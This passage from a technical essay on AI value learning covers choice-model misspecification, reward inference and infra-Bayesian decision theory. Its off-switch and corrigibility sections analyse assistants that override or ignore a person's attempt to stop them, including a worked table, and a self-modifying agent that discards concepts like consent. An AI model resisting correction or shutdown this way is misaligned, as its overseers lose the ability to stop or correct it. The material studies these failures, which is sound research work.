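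Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so even knowing what the person would do in every situation doesn't rule out any reward function.

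Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring simple explanations favours the wrong ones, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Three of the simplest are that she wants nothing and just happens to act as she does, that she wants exactly what she does at each moment, and that she wants the opposite of what she does and plans as badly as possible. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward in any explanation gives another that fits equally well and takes barely longer to describe. A sensible account of a real person is probably much longer, because it would have to record details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways what she will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine.

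Armstrong and Mindermann say that this last step is an argument, not a proof. The whole result also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language. An obvious objection is that people work out what others want all the time and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must then share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone. This seems right, since a designer who insists that beta is positive has already made one such assumption.

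The result therefore does not rule out Boltzmann learning, but it does rule out repairing it by having the machine infer a person's biases and values together from the same behaviour, guided only by a preference for simplicity. A rigid choice model may be wrong, but if it is made flexible enough, the behaviour no longer determines the person's values.

Milder ambiguities arise in ordinary preference data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that when annotators have different preferences, comparisons between pairs of answers cannot reveal what each type of annotator wants. Identifying those preferences requires rankings of three or more answers. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a learner with two candidate goals, where every action that is best for the true goal is also best for the other. Seeing a person take such an action cannot make the learner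 certain of the true goal, however reliable the person is. If both goals have the same single best action, seeing it does not change the learner's belief.

### Which errors in the choice model do harm

Every choice model is somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors are harmless. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour over many steps. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) they assume unlimited data and ask whether the inferred reward ranks all policies as the true reward does, or at least has the same optimal policies. Their main theorems give these answers:

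- A wrong beta does no harm to the Boltzmann model's ranking of policies. Beta only multiplies the utilities, so an error in it rescales them and leaves their order alone. No other error in the choice model is safe by this standard.
- If only the optimal policies matter, the Boltzmann model also copes with any person who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. The customer who overlooks the preselected carrier fails this condition.
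- A model that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour copes with no errors at all.
- A wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a person values later rewards, defeats all the standard models. So does a wrong account of how actions change the world.

The first result covers what the learner eventually concludes, but not how confident it is before then. In the delivery example, the choice of beta moved the odds from 485 million to 1 down to 7 to 1. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly found in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that a robot that acts on the maximum likelihood estimate behaves the same even if beta is wrong, while one that acts on the full posterior may not, because beta sets how strongly the evidence counts against the prior.

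In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount rate need not give a nearly correct reward. They had supposed in 2022 that it would. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error in the discount rate, the distance between the inferred and the true reward can reach 0.5, at which point the two are nearly unrelated.

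Suppose a reward function gives a reward of 990 for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.99, the penalty is worth 990 at the moment of entry, so the two cancel and the visit has no effect on behaviour. A learner that assumes this rate therefore cannot tell whether the reward and penalty are part of what the person values. At a rate of 0.98, the penalty is worth only 980, so each visit has a net value of 10. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand raises that net value to 10,000, but a learner that assumes 0.99 still expects them to have no effect on behaviour.

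Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small errors in the observed behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. This is partly because someone with a faint preference between two options acts almost at random, whichever she prefers, so a tiny error can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate's distance measure ignores how much she cares, so it can count this as a large error even though she might not mind it much. These are also worst cases over all possible reward functions. Restricting the class could exclude the reward functions that produce such large errors, but as Skalse and Abate point out, this helps only if the true reward stays in the class. Protecting against a wrong choice model in this way therefore increases the risk that the true utility is missing.

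Work from 2026 includes both better and worse cases. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a learner that compares whole sequences of events using an imperfect model of the world. Error in the learner's beliefs adds an explicit term to the reward error, alongside the usual term from limited data. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. It obtains general guarantees if she follows the Boltzmann model, but not if she merely makes fewer costly mistakes over time, since she may then reveal too little about the options she rejects. The paper also describes the Boltzmann model as unrealistic here, because following it perfectly would require knowing the exact value of every action.

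Cyclic preferences cause a different problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four answers, in which people prefer b to d 98 percent of the time, d to c 94 percent and c to b 64 percent. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle. Suppose a and b form one group and c and d another. The average log odds in comparisons between the groups favour the first, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward is higher on average for the second. The example is artificial, but it shows that even with unlimited data, the best-fitting reward in the class can get the direction of a preference wrong.

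### When the learner stops listening

A person who sees her assistant going wrong can try to stop it, but whether the assistant has reason to let her depends on what it believes. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a person to allow or stop it. If she always judges correctly, the robot never loses by waiting. When it expects the plan to be good, its gain from waiting is the probability that the plan is bad multiplied by the average harm a bad plan would do. That gain shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain that the plan is good. If she sometimes makes mistakes, waiting can also lose value, and a sufficiently confident robot will go ahead without her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of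 irrationality, and shows that the robot's decision depends on five statistics.

Suppose the delivery assistant proposes a long contract with the cheapest carrier. It takes the contract to be worth +1 if she wants cheapness and −1 if she wants speed, while stopping the plan is worth 0. If p is the probability it assigns to her wanting cheapness and r is the chance that she judges the plan correctly, acting at once is worth 2p − 1 and waiting for her judgment is worth p + r − 1. So the assistant should wait only if r is greater than p.

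| Assistant | Belief that she wants cheapness (p) | Assumed chance that she judges correctly (r) | Does it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any deliveries, beta = 1 | 0.5 | 0.73 | Yes |
| After 100 deliveries, beta fixed at 1 | 0.999999998 | 0.73 | No |
| After 100 deliveries, beta fitted | 0.88 | 0.60 | No |

Fitting beta made the assistant less sure of her values, but it also made the assistant trust her judgement less, and it still overrides her. Her objections do count as evidence. With beta fixed at 1, each objection divides the odds that she wants cheapness by e, so 20 objections would bring the odds back to even. If she kept objecting after that, the assistant would conclude that she wants speed.

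A robot is sometimes right to override a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with the right model and prior never does worse on average than one that obeys every order, and does better when the person is imperfect. In their simulations, a robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot obey more than it would have with the true model, but it still ended up doing better than the blindly obedient one.

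Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that the reassuring theorems assume the robot's posterior is correct, so they fail exactly when people most need an off switch. In his basic game, one action is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and another is always worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and believes that the first action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person tells it. She loses 50 in 5 percent of games, and this average loss of 2.5 per game outweighs any gains because no game is worth more than 2 to her. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it.

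Hard-coding the robot to obey the switch raises the value of the game to 0.9, but only if the robot cannot avoid the situations where the switch works. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from the rest of the system. He designed these games to produce failures, so they don't measure how often such failures would occur. They do show that uncertainty within a wrong class cannot replace a switch that works regardless of what the robot believes.

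### Noticing the misfit, and adding what is missing

A learner could instead watch for signs that none of its hypotheses fits. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm infer beta together with the person's objective. In their main example, a person pushes the arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot cannot represent distance from the table. Her push is unlikely under every objective the robot can represent, so the inferred beta is low for all of them. The robot treats this as a sign that none of its objectives explains her push. The researchers tested the method on recorded demonstrations and in a user study with physical corrections. All the tasks involved motion planning with few candidate features.

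In the delivery example, the fitted beta of 0.41 would be such a warning if the designer had good reason to expect a value near 1. Without that expectation, the customer could equally just be careless. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise, especially when its hypothesis class is rich enough to explain most individual inputs. They suggest collecting many varied inputs, since eventually no single hypothesis will explain them all.

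Milli and colleagues use a different test. A robot with the right features, acting on the maximum likelihood estimate, should nearly always agree with a person's first order. Their robot obeys ten orders, then checks how many it would have followed if each had been the first. If that share is well below 100%, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were missing.

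Carey found a case in which the robot passes the test but still behaves badly. Suppose the robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It sees the person choose that action every time, scores its own predictions as perfect, and then performs the bad version indefinitely. If the good version was shutting down, the robot ignores the off switch even though it passed the test.

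The two methods also respond differently to signs of misfit. Milli's robot obeys the person when it detects misfit, whereas a low beta tends to have the opposite effect. It flattens the likelihood, so the robot learns less from what the person does, and in the off-switch game it gives the robot less reason to wait for her judgement. That may be sensible when she is careless, but it is the wrong response when she is pushing for something the robot cannot represent. A designer who uses beta as an alarm therefore needs a separate rule for how the robot should respond. Deferring to her seems the safer default unless her mistakes are likely to be dangerous.

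Adding features deals with the missing utility directly, and Milli's simulations suggest that too many features are better than too few. If the delivery assistant had given a thousandth of its prior weight to "wants privacy", that hypothesis would have overtaken "wants cheapness" after about 16 typical deliveries. But the assistant would also have needed to record what information each carrier asks for, and someone would have had to think of privacy beforehand. A larger hypothesis class also fits more behaviour by chance, which makes the remaining gaps harder to detect.

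A feature may also be lost after someone has added it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) considers agents that can modify their own hypothesis spaces. Such an agent might remove concepts such as consent or harm because they seem redundant for earning reward. It would then treat human corrections about them as noise or isolated exceptions. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not claim to have validated it on deployed systems.

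## How does infra-Bayesianism describe a world it cannot fully model?

The probability distributions in an infra-Bayesian hypothesis agree on what the learner claims to know and differ in every possible way on the rest.

### From one probability to a range

Suppose the commuter learns that a regular driver takes her bus on 60 percent of mornings and is late on 10 percent of those. A relief driver takes the other 40 percent, and she knows nothing about him. He might always be punctual, always be late, or be late on the mornings when it is worst for her. She has no probability to assign to his being late, so her uncertainty about him is Knightian. This differs from having little confidence in a probability, because if she guessed that he is late half the time, she would act on 50 percent however unsure she was.

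The regular driver contributes 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to the chance of a late bus, and the relief driver adds anything from 0 to 0.4. Her belief is therefore the range of late rates from 0.06 to 0.46. This range is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means the set includes its boundary, so a worst member always exists. "Convex" means that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every mixture of them. Requiring convexity doesn't change any decision here, because a mixture is never worse than the worse of its parts.

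The lower expectation of a quantity f is the smallest expected value that any member of the credal set C gives it:

E(f) = min over P in C of [ sum over outcomes x of P(x) × f(x) ]

The commuter still loses 20 minutes if the bus is late and 5.5 minutes if she takes the tram. Counting lost minutes as negative, the bus has a lower expectation of −20 × 0.46 = −9.2 and the tram has one of −5.5. The maximin rule chooses the option with the highest lower expectation, so she takes the tram, and −5.5 is her maximin value. If the relief driver took only 10 percent of mornings, the worst late rate would be 0.19 and the bus's lower expectation would be −3.8, so she would take the bus. When a credal set has only one member, the lower expectation is the ordinary expected value and maximin is ordinary Bayesian choice.

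On the AXRP podcast, Filan asked Kosoy why a Bayesian couldn't just average over the set. She replied that any average makes definite predictions about the part of the world that the set was supposed to leave open. If the commuter averages evenly over the relief driver's possible late rates, she gets an overall late rate of 0.26 and an expected delay of 5.2 minutes, so she takes the bus. If he is late every time, she loses an average of 9.2 minutes a morning. She could learn his late rate from experience if it were steady, but nothing she knows implies that it is. If her set is right, the maximin rule guarantees that she loses no more than 5.5 minutes on average, whatever he does, while planning for the best member of the set would give her no guarantee.

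### A hypothesis that can be true without being complete

For a single decision, the agent only needs a credal set for each option. An agent that acts many times must also account for how its actions affect later events. The hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism, called laws (in full, crisp causal laws), therefore assign to each policy a credal set over the sequences of actions and observations that might follow. One law about the bus is that the chance of a late bus each morning is between 0.06 and 0.46, whatever has happened before.

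*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* calls an environment compatible with a law if, for every policy, the distribution over sequences that the policy and environment produce together belongs to the set the law assigns to that policy. A law is true if the real environment is compatible with it. The central idea of infra-Bayesianism is that the agent needs only a true but partial description of the world. The relief driver could follow a rule that no computer could calculate, change his habits every week, or react to what the commuter did the day before. The law would still be true as long as the chance of a late bus, given everything that has happened so far, stayed within the range.

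The same work gives the example of a conservation group that decides each year whether to protect a population of Sumatran tigers from poachers or spend the money elsewhere. If the group does nothing, the tigers' risk of local extinction depends on how well their core subpopulations are connected, which is hard to measure and changes with conditions such as the supply of prey. The group's best estimate of the yearly risk is 20 percent if connectivity is 25 percent, and 8 percent if connectivity is 50 percent. So it adopts a law under which the risk lies between 8 and 20 percent. This range depends only on whether the tigers have survived so far and what the group does this year, but the actual risk within it can depend on the population's entire history.

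A modeller can also obtain a law by simplifying a detailed model. She merges states whose differences she doesn't want to track. For each merged state and action, she collects the distributions over what happens next from all the original states inside it, and takes the smallest credal set that contains them. If the detailed model was true, so is the resulting law, and any limit on a policy's losses under the law also holds in the detailed model. An ordinary probability model of the merged states would need a single distribution over what happens next, but usually there isn't one, because the distribution depends on which original state the world is in.

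Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, study a simple mathematical version, in which the learner repeatedly picks an option and sees an outcome. Each hypothesis h gives every option x a credal set h(x). In each round an adversary may choose any distribution in the set that the true hypothesis gives to the learner's option, and nature draws the outcome from it. The value of an option under h, and the value of h as a whole, are

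v(x) = min over P in h(x) of the expected reward of x under P

V = max over options x of v(x)

V is again the maximin value, and Kosoy and Pathak measure regret against it. It is the most that someone could guarantee if they knew the true hypothesis but not what the adversary would do. In Kosoy and Pathak's main example, a hypothesis is a list of linear equations that connect the chosen option to the average outcome, and the adversary can do anything that satisfies the equations.

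Several laws can be true at once. Kosoy's example on AXRP is an endless string of bits. One law might fix every even-numbered bit at zero, another might restrict only the odd-numbered bits, and a third might relate each bit to the next. The same string can satisfy all three. Whenever two laws are true, so is the law that combines their restrictions. The combined law rules out everything that either law rules out, so its maximin value is at least as high as either law's. If the commuter also learned that the chance of a late bus never exceeds 0.25, her range would narrow to between 0.06 and 0.25, and the bus would be worth −5.

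The agent doesn't have to find the narrowest true law. Kosoy and Pathak point out that if the adversary never uses some of its freedom, the agent can't tell that the adversary had that freedom, and this does no harm. A law that allows anything to happen is true of every world, so an agent that includes it always has a true hypothesis. But this law guarantees only what the agent could secure no matter what happens, which in most real problems is very little. In practice, the agent's class needs to contain a true law that is narrow enough to be useful.

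### A bet against someone who can predict you

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to argue that Bayesian agents need something like this. There are two yes-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A predictor called Omega chooses which question to ask, and it is good at foreseeing both the answers and its opponent's reply. The opponent can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

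Bob is a Bayesian with one joint distribution over the two answers and Omega's choice, and he assumes that his bet has no effect on which answer is correct. Once he hears the question, he gives at least one of the two replies a probability of one half or more. Betting on that reply has an expected value of at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05, so he always bets. He would do so under any joint distribution, even one in which Omega's choice of question reveals a lot about the answer. But the replies he would give to the two questions are both correct only a quarter of the time. In the other three quarters, Omega can ask him a question that he will get wrong. He therefore loses an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1.10 = $0.475 per round.

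Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains every joint distribution that Bob might have held, and so every way in which Omega might choose its question. Suppose she plans to answer yes to both questions. One member of her set is this:

| Correct answers | Probability | Question Omega asks | Result of betting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 1/4 | Either | +$1.10 |
| Yes, no | 1/4 | Second | −$1 |
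| No, yes | 1/4 | First | −$1 |
| No, no | 1/4 | Either | −$1 |

This also averages −$0.475, and no member of the set is worse for her plan. Every other pair of replies that includes a bet has a similar worst case. Betting on only one question is slightly worse, at −$0.50, because Omega might ask that question exactly when she would get it wrong. Declining both is worth zero under every member, so she does that.

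Gelb's term "Dutch book" seems too strong for Bob's losses. A Dutch book is a series of bets that look fair in advance but guarantee a loss, whereas Bob wins one round in four and loses over time because Omega knows answers that he doesn't. In the classical Dutch book argument, the bookmaker doesn't need to know more than the bettor, so the loss shows that the bettor's own beliefs are contradictory. Losing to someone better informed doesn't show this. Bob's problem is that no distribution of the type he considers would ever lead him to decline a bet, however much he has lost.

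Bob could avoid this by modelling Omega's choice as dependent on his own. Every plan to bet would then have a negative value, so he would decline. Gelb says the drawback is giving up the normal causal assumption and postulating "an odd causal structure about the world". But Bob only has to believe that Omega predicted his reply and chose the question accordingly, which is what happened. He doesn't have to believe that his reply changes any answer. He does have to evaluate his whole policy before he hears the question, and he needs a hypothesis about how Omega uses its predictions. Ingrid needs no such hypothesis. Omega's choice is independent of her bets in every distribution in her set, but she takes the minimum separately for each policy, so the worst distribution changes with her policy, as if Omega were responding to it.

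A coin toss that Omega cannot predict would also help. If Bob uses one to choose his reply, he is right half the time whichever question Omega asks, and he gains $0.05 a round on average. But his decision rule gives him no reason to use it, because by his own calculation a fixed reply is always at least as good. Ingrid's set gives the coin policy a lower expectation of $0.05, so she should bet if she has such a coin. Gelb's conclusion that she declines therefore depends on her having no secure source of randomness. The bet is a good argument against Bayesian agents whose hypotheses don't allow the world to respond to their policy, but a much weaker one against Bayesians in general.

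### Older work on sets of probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term "credal set", and in a 1991 book Peter Walley set out a general theory of imprecise probability built around such sets. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the maximin rule from a short list of axioms about preferences. They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as if maximizing a lower expectation over some set of distributions. Under one axiom, which expresses an aversion to uncertainty, a person who is indifferent between two gambles likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one.

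Daniel Ellsberg had described behaviour that these axioms allow. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think black is less likely than red, and the second suggests the opposite, so no single probability for black explains both. Both preferences make sense if people rank bets by their lower expectations over a credal set in which the chance of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. For a $1 prize, these are 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 2/3 for black or yellow, and 1/3 for red or yellow.

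On AXRP, Kosoy said that she had built on imprecise probability, though she hadn't read much about it when she had the idea. She described the main novelty of her work with Appel, published from 2020 onward, as connecting imprecise probability to the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by acting. Earlier researchers had already used worst-case planning in problems with many steps. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares infra-Bayesianism with this older work on robust decision processes, in which the planner chooses the policy that has the best worst-case result across a set of models. Outcomes in these models typically depend only on the agent's actions, not on its policy as a whole.

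The infra-Bayesian agent also has to learn which of many laws hold. Kosoy and Appel generalized credal sets to infradistributions because updating each member of a credal set by Bayes' rule can lead an agent to abandon the plan it judged best before the update.

### Should a rational belief be a single number?

Many Bayesians reject sets of probabilities as a model of rational belief. As Karge (2021) describes the Bayesian view, a person's degrees of belief should be represented by a single probability function, so that she is, for example, 70 percent sure it will rain tomorrow. Adam Elga defended this view in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) with two bets on the same claim. The first loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both is certain to make $5.

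Suppose a person's credal set for the claim runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The first bet has its lowest expected value, −$5, at 0.8, and the second has its lowest, −$7.50, at 0.1. If she judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value, she will decline both and miss a certain gain. Elga argued that no rational person who knew both bets were coming would do this, and that no satisfactory rule for acting on imprecise beliefs forbids declining both.

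She does better if she applies the maximin rule to complete plans.

| Plan | Lower expectation |
|---|---|
| Take both bets | +$5 |
| Take only the first | −$5 |
| Take only the second | −$7.50 |
| Take neither | $0 |

Taking both bets is clearly the best plan, and once she has the first, she has every reason to take the second, because it raises her worst case from −$5 to +$5. Infra-Bayesian agents choose among policies, which are complete plans, so they avoid the trap in Elga's example. Philosophers made related replies in 2014. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich defended the maximin rule against Elga, and Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argued that people with imprecise beliefs can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

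These replies help only a person who plans ahead. If she doesn't know that the second bet is coming, she will decline the first and then the second. Someone with a sharp belief who values every dollar equally can judge each bet separately, because expected values add up. Lower expectations don't add up this way. Here they are −5 and −7.5 for the separate bets but +5 for the two together, so a person without a sharp belief has to keep track of everything she has at stake. That is a disadvantage, but it doesn't make her irrational.

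Another objection is that the choice of a set is just as arbitrary as the choice of a prior. This has some force, because the commuter's decision depends on the edge of her set as sensitively as a Bayesian's can depend on her prior. If the relief driver takes 20 percent of mornings, the worst late rate is 0.28, the bus is worth −5.6, and the commuter should take the tram. If he takes 19 percent, the bus is worth −5.42 and she should take the bus. In the tiger example, the range of 8 to 20 percent rests on two estimates of connectivity, and the real connectivity could fall below 25 percent.

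If the set is too wide, the law is still true and the agent only gets a weaker guarantee, but if it is too narrow, the law may be false and the agent may lose the guarantee entirely. A designer who is unsure therefore knows to err toward a wider set, whereas she wouldn't know which way to err if she had to choose a single distribution. She still has to decide how wide to make the set, because if she keeps widening it she ends up with the law that allows anything.

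### Probabilities over laws

The agent can avoid relying on one set by considering many laws, wide and narrow, and giving each a prior weight. The value of a policy is then the weighted average of its lower expectations:

value of policy = sum over laws of w(law) × lower expectation of the policy's reward under that law

Suppose the commuter gives weight 0.25 to the law with late rates from 0.06 to 0.46, and 0.75 to a narrower law with rates from 0.10 to 0.20. The bus is worth −9.2 under the first and −4 under the second, so its combined value is 0.25 × −9.2 + 0.75 × −4 = −5.3, and she takes it. She would get the same result by averaging one distribution from each set with these weights, and collecting every such average. Aryal and colleagues call this a classical mixture. In their Knightian mixture, she would merge the two sets without weights and plan for the worst member of either. The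 bus would then be worth −9.2, and she would take the tram.

The weights make the agent less cautious than the maximin rule might suggest. If a law allows a meteor to destroy everything whatever the agent does, every policy has the same lower expectation under that law, so the law adds the same amount to every policy's value and does not affect the agent's choice. The weights also give the agent a reason to learn. If the commuter held only the wide law, she would not take the bus however many mornings it had been on time, because the law would still allow a late rate of 0.46 the next day.

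Readers have asked Kosoy how such a prior can be justified. One found it strange to assign probabilities to laws, when agents use laws because the truth lies outside the hypothesis space and they can't assign probabilities to it. Kosoy answered first that the prior is optional, since her papers prove guarantees that hold for every law in a class without weighting the laws. An agent could also have a credal set of priors over laws, which would include an ordinary prior and a pure worst case as special cases.

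She also gave a positive argument for the weights. Her hypothesis class doesn't contain the truth, but it probably contains an informative law that describes the truth more coarsely. Suppose someone starts with a prior over complete descriptions of the world that favours simple ones but requires far too much computation to use. For each description, she picks a tractable law that the description satisfies. The weights on the descriptions then carry over to the laws.

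Kosoy's other suggestion was to treat the weights as priorities. Complex laws are harder to learn, so a designer should accept more regret under them. If a policy's average regret under the prior is R, its regret under a law with weight w can be at most R/w, so halving the weight doubles the limit.

This last reading seems the easiest to defend. Several laws can be true at once, so weights that add up to one can't be the probabilities that the laws are true. For example, the law that allows anything is certainly true, but a sensible prior would give it very little weight. On Kosoy's coarsening argument, a law's weight is the probability that the designer would have picked it to stand in for the true description, so it depends on how she picks. If the weights are priorities, she doesn't need to interpret them as probabilities, though she still has to choose them.

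## How does an infra-Bayesian agent update on evidence?

Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. A bettor who goes by lower expectations prefers a $1 bet on "black or yellow", worth 2/3, to one on "red or yellow", worth 1/3. Suppose somebody draws a ball and will tell her whether it is yellow. If it is, she gets $1. If it isn't, she chooses between betting on black and betting on red. These are the same two bets as before, so she plans to choose black. But if she learns that the ball isn't yellow and updates her credal set in the most obvious way, she will choose red.

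### Conditioning each member separately

The obvious way is to apply Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set and keep all the results. Let β be the probability of black, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The ball is not yellow with probability 1/3 + β, so

P(red | not yellow) = (1/3) / (1/3 + β), which ranges from 1/3 to 1

P(black | not yellow) = β / (1/3 + β), which ranges from 0 to 2/3

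The lower expectation is now 0 for black and 1/3 for red, so she bets on red. She has ended up with "red or yellow", which she valued at half as much as the plan she abandoned, even though that plan already allowed for what she has learned. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) finds the same reversal in an urn whose contents are much less uncertain, so the reversal doesn't require extreme ignorance.

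An agent is dynamically consistent if it still wants to carry out its best plan when the evidence it planned for arrives. The bettor is inconsistent partly because she forgets how well each member of her set predicted the evidence. "Not yellow" was certain if the urn has no yellow balls, but had only a 1/3 chance if it has no black ones. She also forgets what she would have won on yellow. The urn with no black balls is the worst one for a bet on black, but it would have given her a 2/3 chance of drawing yellow and winning anyway.

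### Recording the branches that did not happen

Kosoy and Appel's rule keeps both pieces of information. It works with a-measures (short for affine measures), which are pairs (m, b). Here m is a probability distribution multiplied by a scale factor, so its total need not be 1, and b is a constant of at least zero. If f gives the payoff in each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the value of f under the a-measure is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of m(x) × f(x) over all outcomes x.

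An infradistribution is a set of a-measures that the agent evaluates by its worst member:

E(f) = min over (m, b) in the set of [ m(f) + b ]

The set must be closed and convex, and under it a payoff of 0 everywhere must have value 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere must have value 1. A credal set is the special case in which every measure m has total mass 1 and every constant b is 0.

When evidence rules out some outcomes, each a-measure changes as follows:

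(m, b) → (m restricted to the outcomes still possible, b + the value m assigned to the outcomes ruled out)

To calculate that value, the agent needs a function g that gives the payoff it would have received in each ruled-out outcome. Aryal and colleagues describe the constant as value that the observation has already settled. Because the agent doesn't rescale each m to total 1, a member that gave the evidence a low probability keeps a small m.

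For the urn, it is enough to follow the two extreme members. All the others are mixtures of these, and the update turns mixtures into mixtures. After "not yellow", with $1 at stake on yellow, they become:

| Urn | m(red) | m(black) | b | Value of betting on black | Value of betting on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| No yellow balls | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
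| Worst case | | | | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Black scores 2/3 and red 1/3, exactly as before the draw, so she keeps to her plan.

The last step is normalization, which puts the scores back on a scale from 0 to 1. Write E[f, g] for the original lower expectation of a plan that pays f in the outcomes still possible and g in those ruled out. The updated value of f is then

E(f | evidence) = ( E[f, g] − E[0, g] ) / ( E[1, g] − E[0, g] )

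In the urn example, E[0, g] is 0 and E[1, g] is 1, so normalization changes nothing. In general, it changes the scores but not their order, because only E[f, g] depends on what the agent does next. E[f, g] is the value the complete plan had at the start, so the agent ranks its options after the evidence in the same order as it ranked the corresponding plans before. The rule is undefined when the denominator is zero, which happens when nothing the agent could still receive would improve its worst case. Bayes' rule is also undefined for evidence with probability zero.

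If the set contains a single probability distribution, E[f, g] splits into a part for the possible outcomes and a part for the ruled-out ones. The second part is the same in every term of the formula, so it cancels, which leaves Bayes' rule, m(f over the possible outcomes) / m(possible outcomes). An ordinary Bayesian can therefore ignore the ruled-out outcomes and still be dynamically consistent.

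### The same evidence with different stakes

Now suppose yellow pays nothing. Before the draw, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0. After the bettor learns that the ball is not yellow, every constant is zero, the scores before normalization are still 1/3 and 0, and she chooses red. Her evidence and remaining options are the same as when yellow paid $1, but her choice is different.

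A rule that depends only on the evidence and the remaining options must give the same answer both times, so it breaks one of the two plans. Hanany and Klibanoff use this argument against many earlier proposals. Maximum likelihood updating, for example, keeps only the members that gave the evidence the highest probability. Here that leaves the urn with no yellow balls, where black has a probability of 2/3. A bettor who follows this rule keeps to her plan when yellow pays $1 but abandons it when yellow pays nothing.

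Hanany and Klibanoff's own rules apply Bayes' rule to only some members of the set and choose which ones to suit the decision. With only the original two options in each decision, one compromise could suit both decisions, such as keeping only the urn with 30 balls of each colour, in which red and black are equally likely. Hanany and Klibanoff rule this out by adding a third option, which in Ellsberg's urn could, for example, pay a certain 60 cents if the ball isn't yellow. Both original plans stay the same, but to prefer red to the 60 cents the agent must give red a probability of at least 0.6, and to prefer black she must give black at least 0.6, so no single belief supports both choices.

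The infra-Bayesian rule does not need to discard members, because their constants change with what the ruled-out outcomes would have paid. That payoff can even determine which member sets the worst case. Suppose one member gave the evidence a probability of 0.5, another gave it 0.01, and both now predict a payoff of 0.6. If the ruled-out outcomes paid nothing, the members are worth 0.3 and 0.006, so the member that predicted the evidence badly sets the worst case. If those outcomes paid 1, the values are 0.8 and 0.996, and the worst case comes from the member that predicted well.

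The blog post *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates the second case with a search for a lost phone. The hypothesis that fitted the evidence badly gains a lot of mass, and the post warns that this makes updates very sensitive to outliers. But the gain comes from the value of the ruled-out outcomes, and under the maximin rule a larger constant makes a member less likely to be the worst. The badly fitting member therefore has more influence when the ruled-out outcomes had little value to the agent.

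The stakes also affect how an agent learns which law to trust. An agent with a prior over laws multiplies each law's weight by the denominator of the normalization formula, E[1, g] − E[0, g], calculated under that law. This factor is the ordinary probability of the evidence when the law has a single distribution. For other laws, it measures how much the agent still has at stake.

Suppose the bettor gives half her weight to the law that describes Ellsberg's urn and half to a law under which the urn has exactly 30 balls of each colour. When she hears "not yellow", she multiplies the second law's weight by 2/3, whatever yellow pays. She multiplies the first law's weight by 1/3 if yellow pays nothing and by 1 if yellow pays $1. After she rescales the weights to sum to 1, the first law's weight has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3 if yellow pays nothing, and risen to 3/5 if yellow pays $1. These weights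 can't be degrees of belief in the usual sense, since a person's stake in an outcome is no evidence about the urn.

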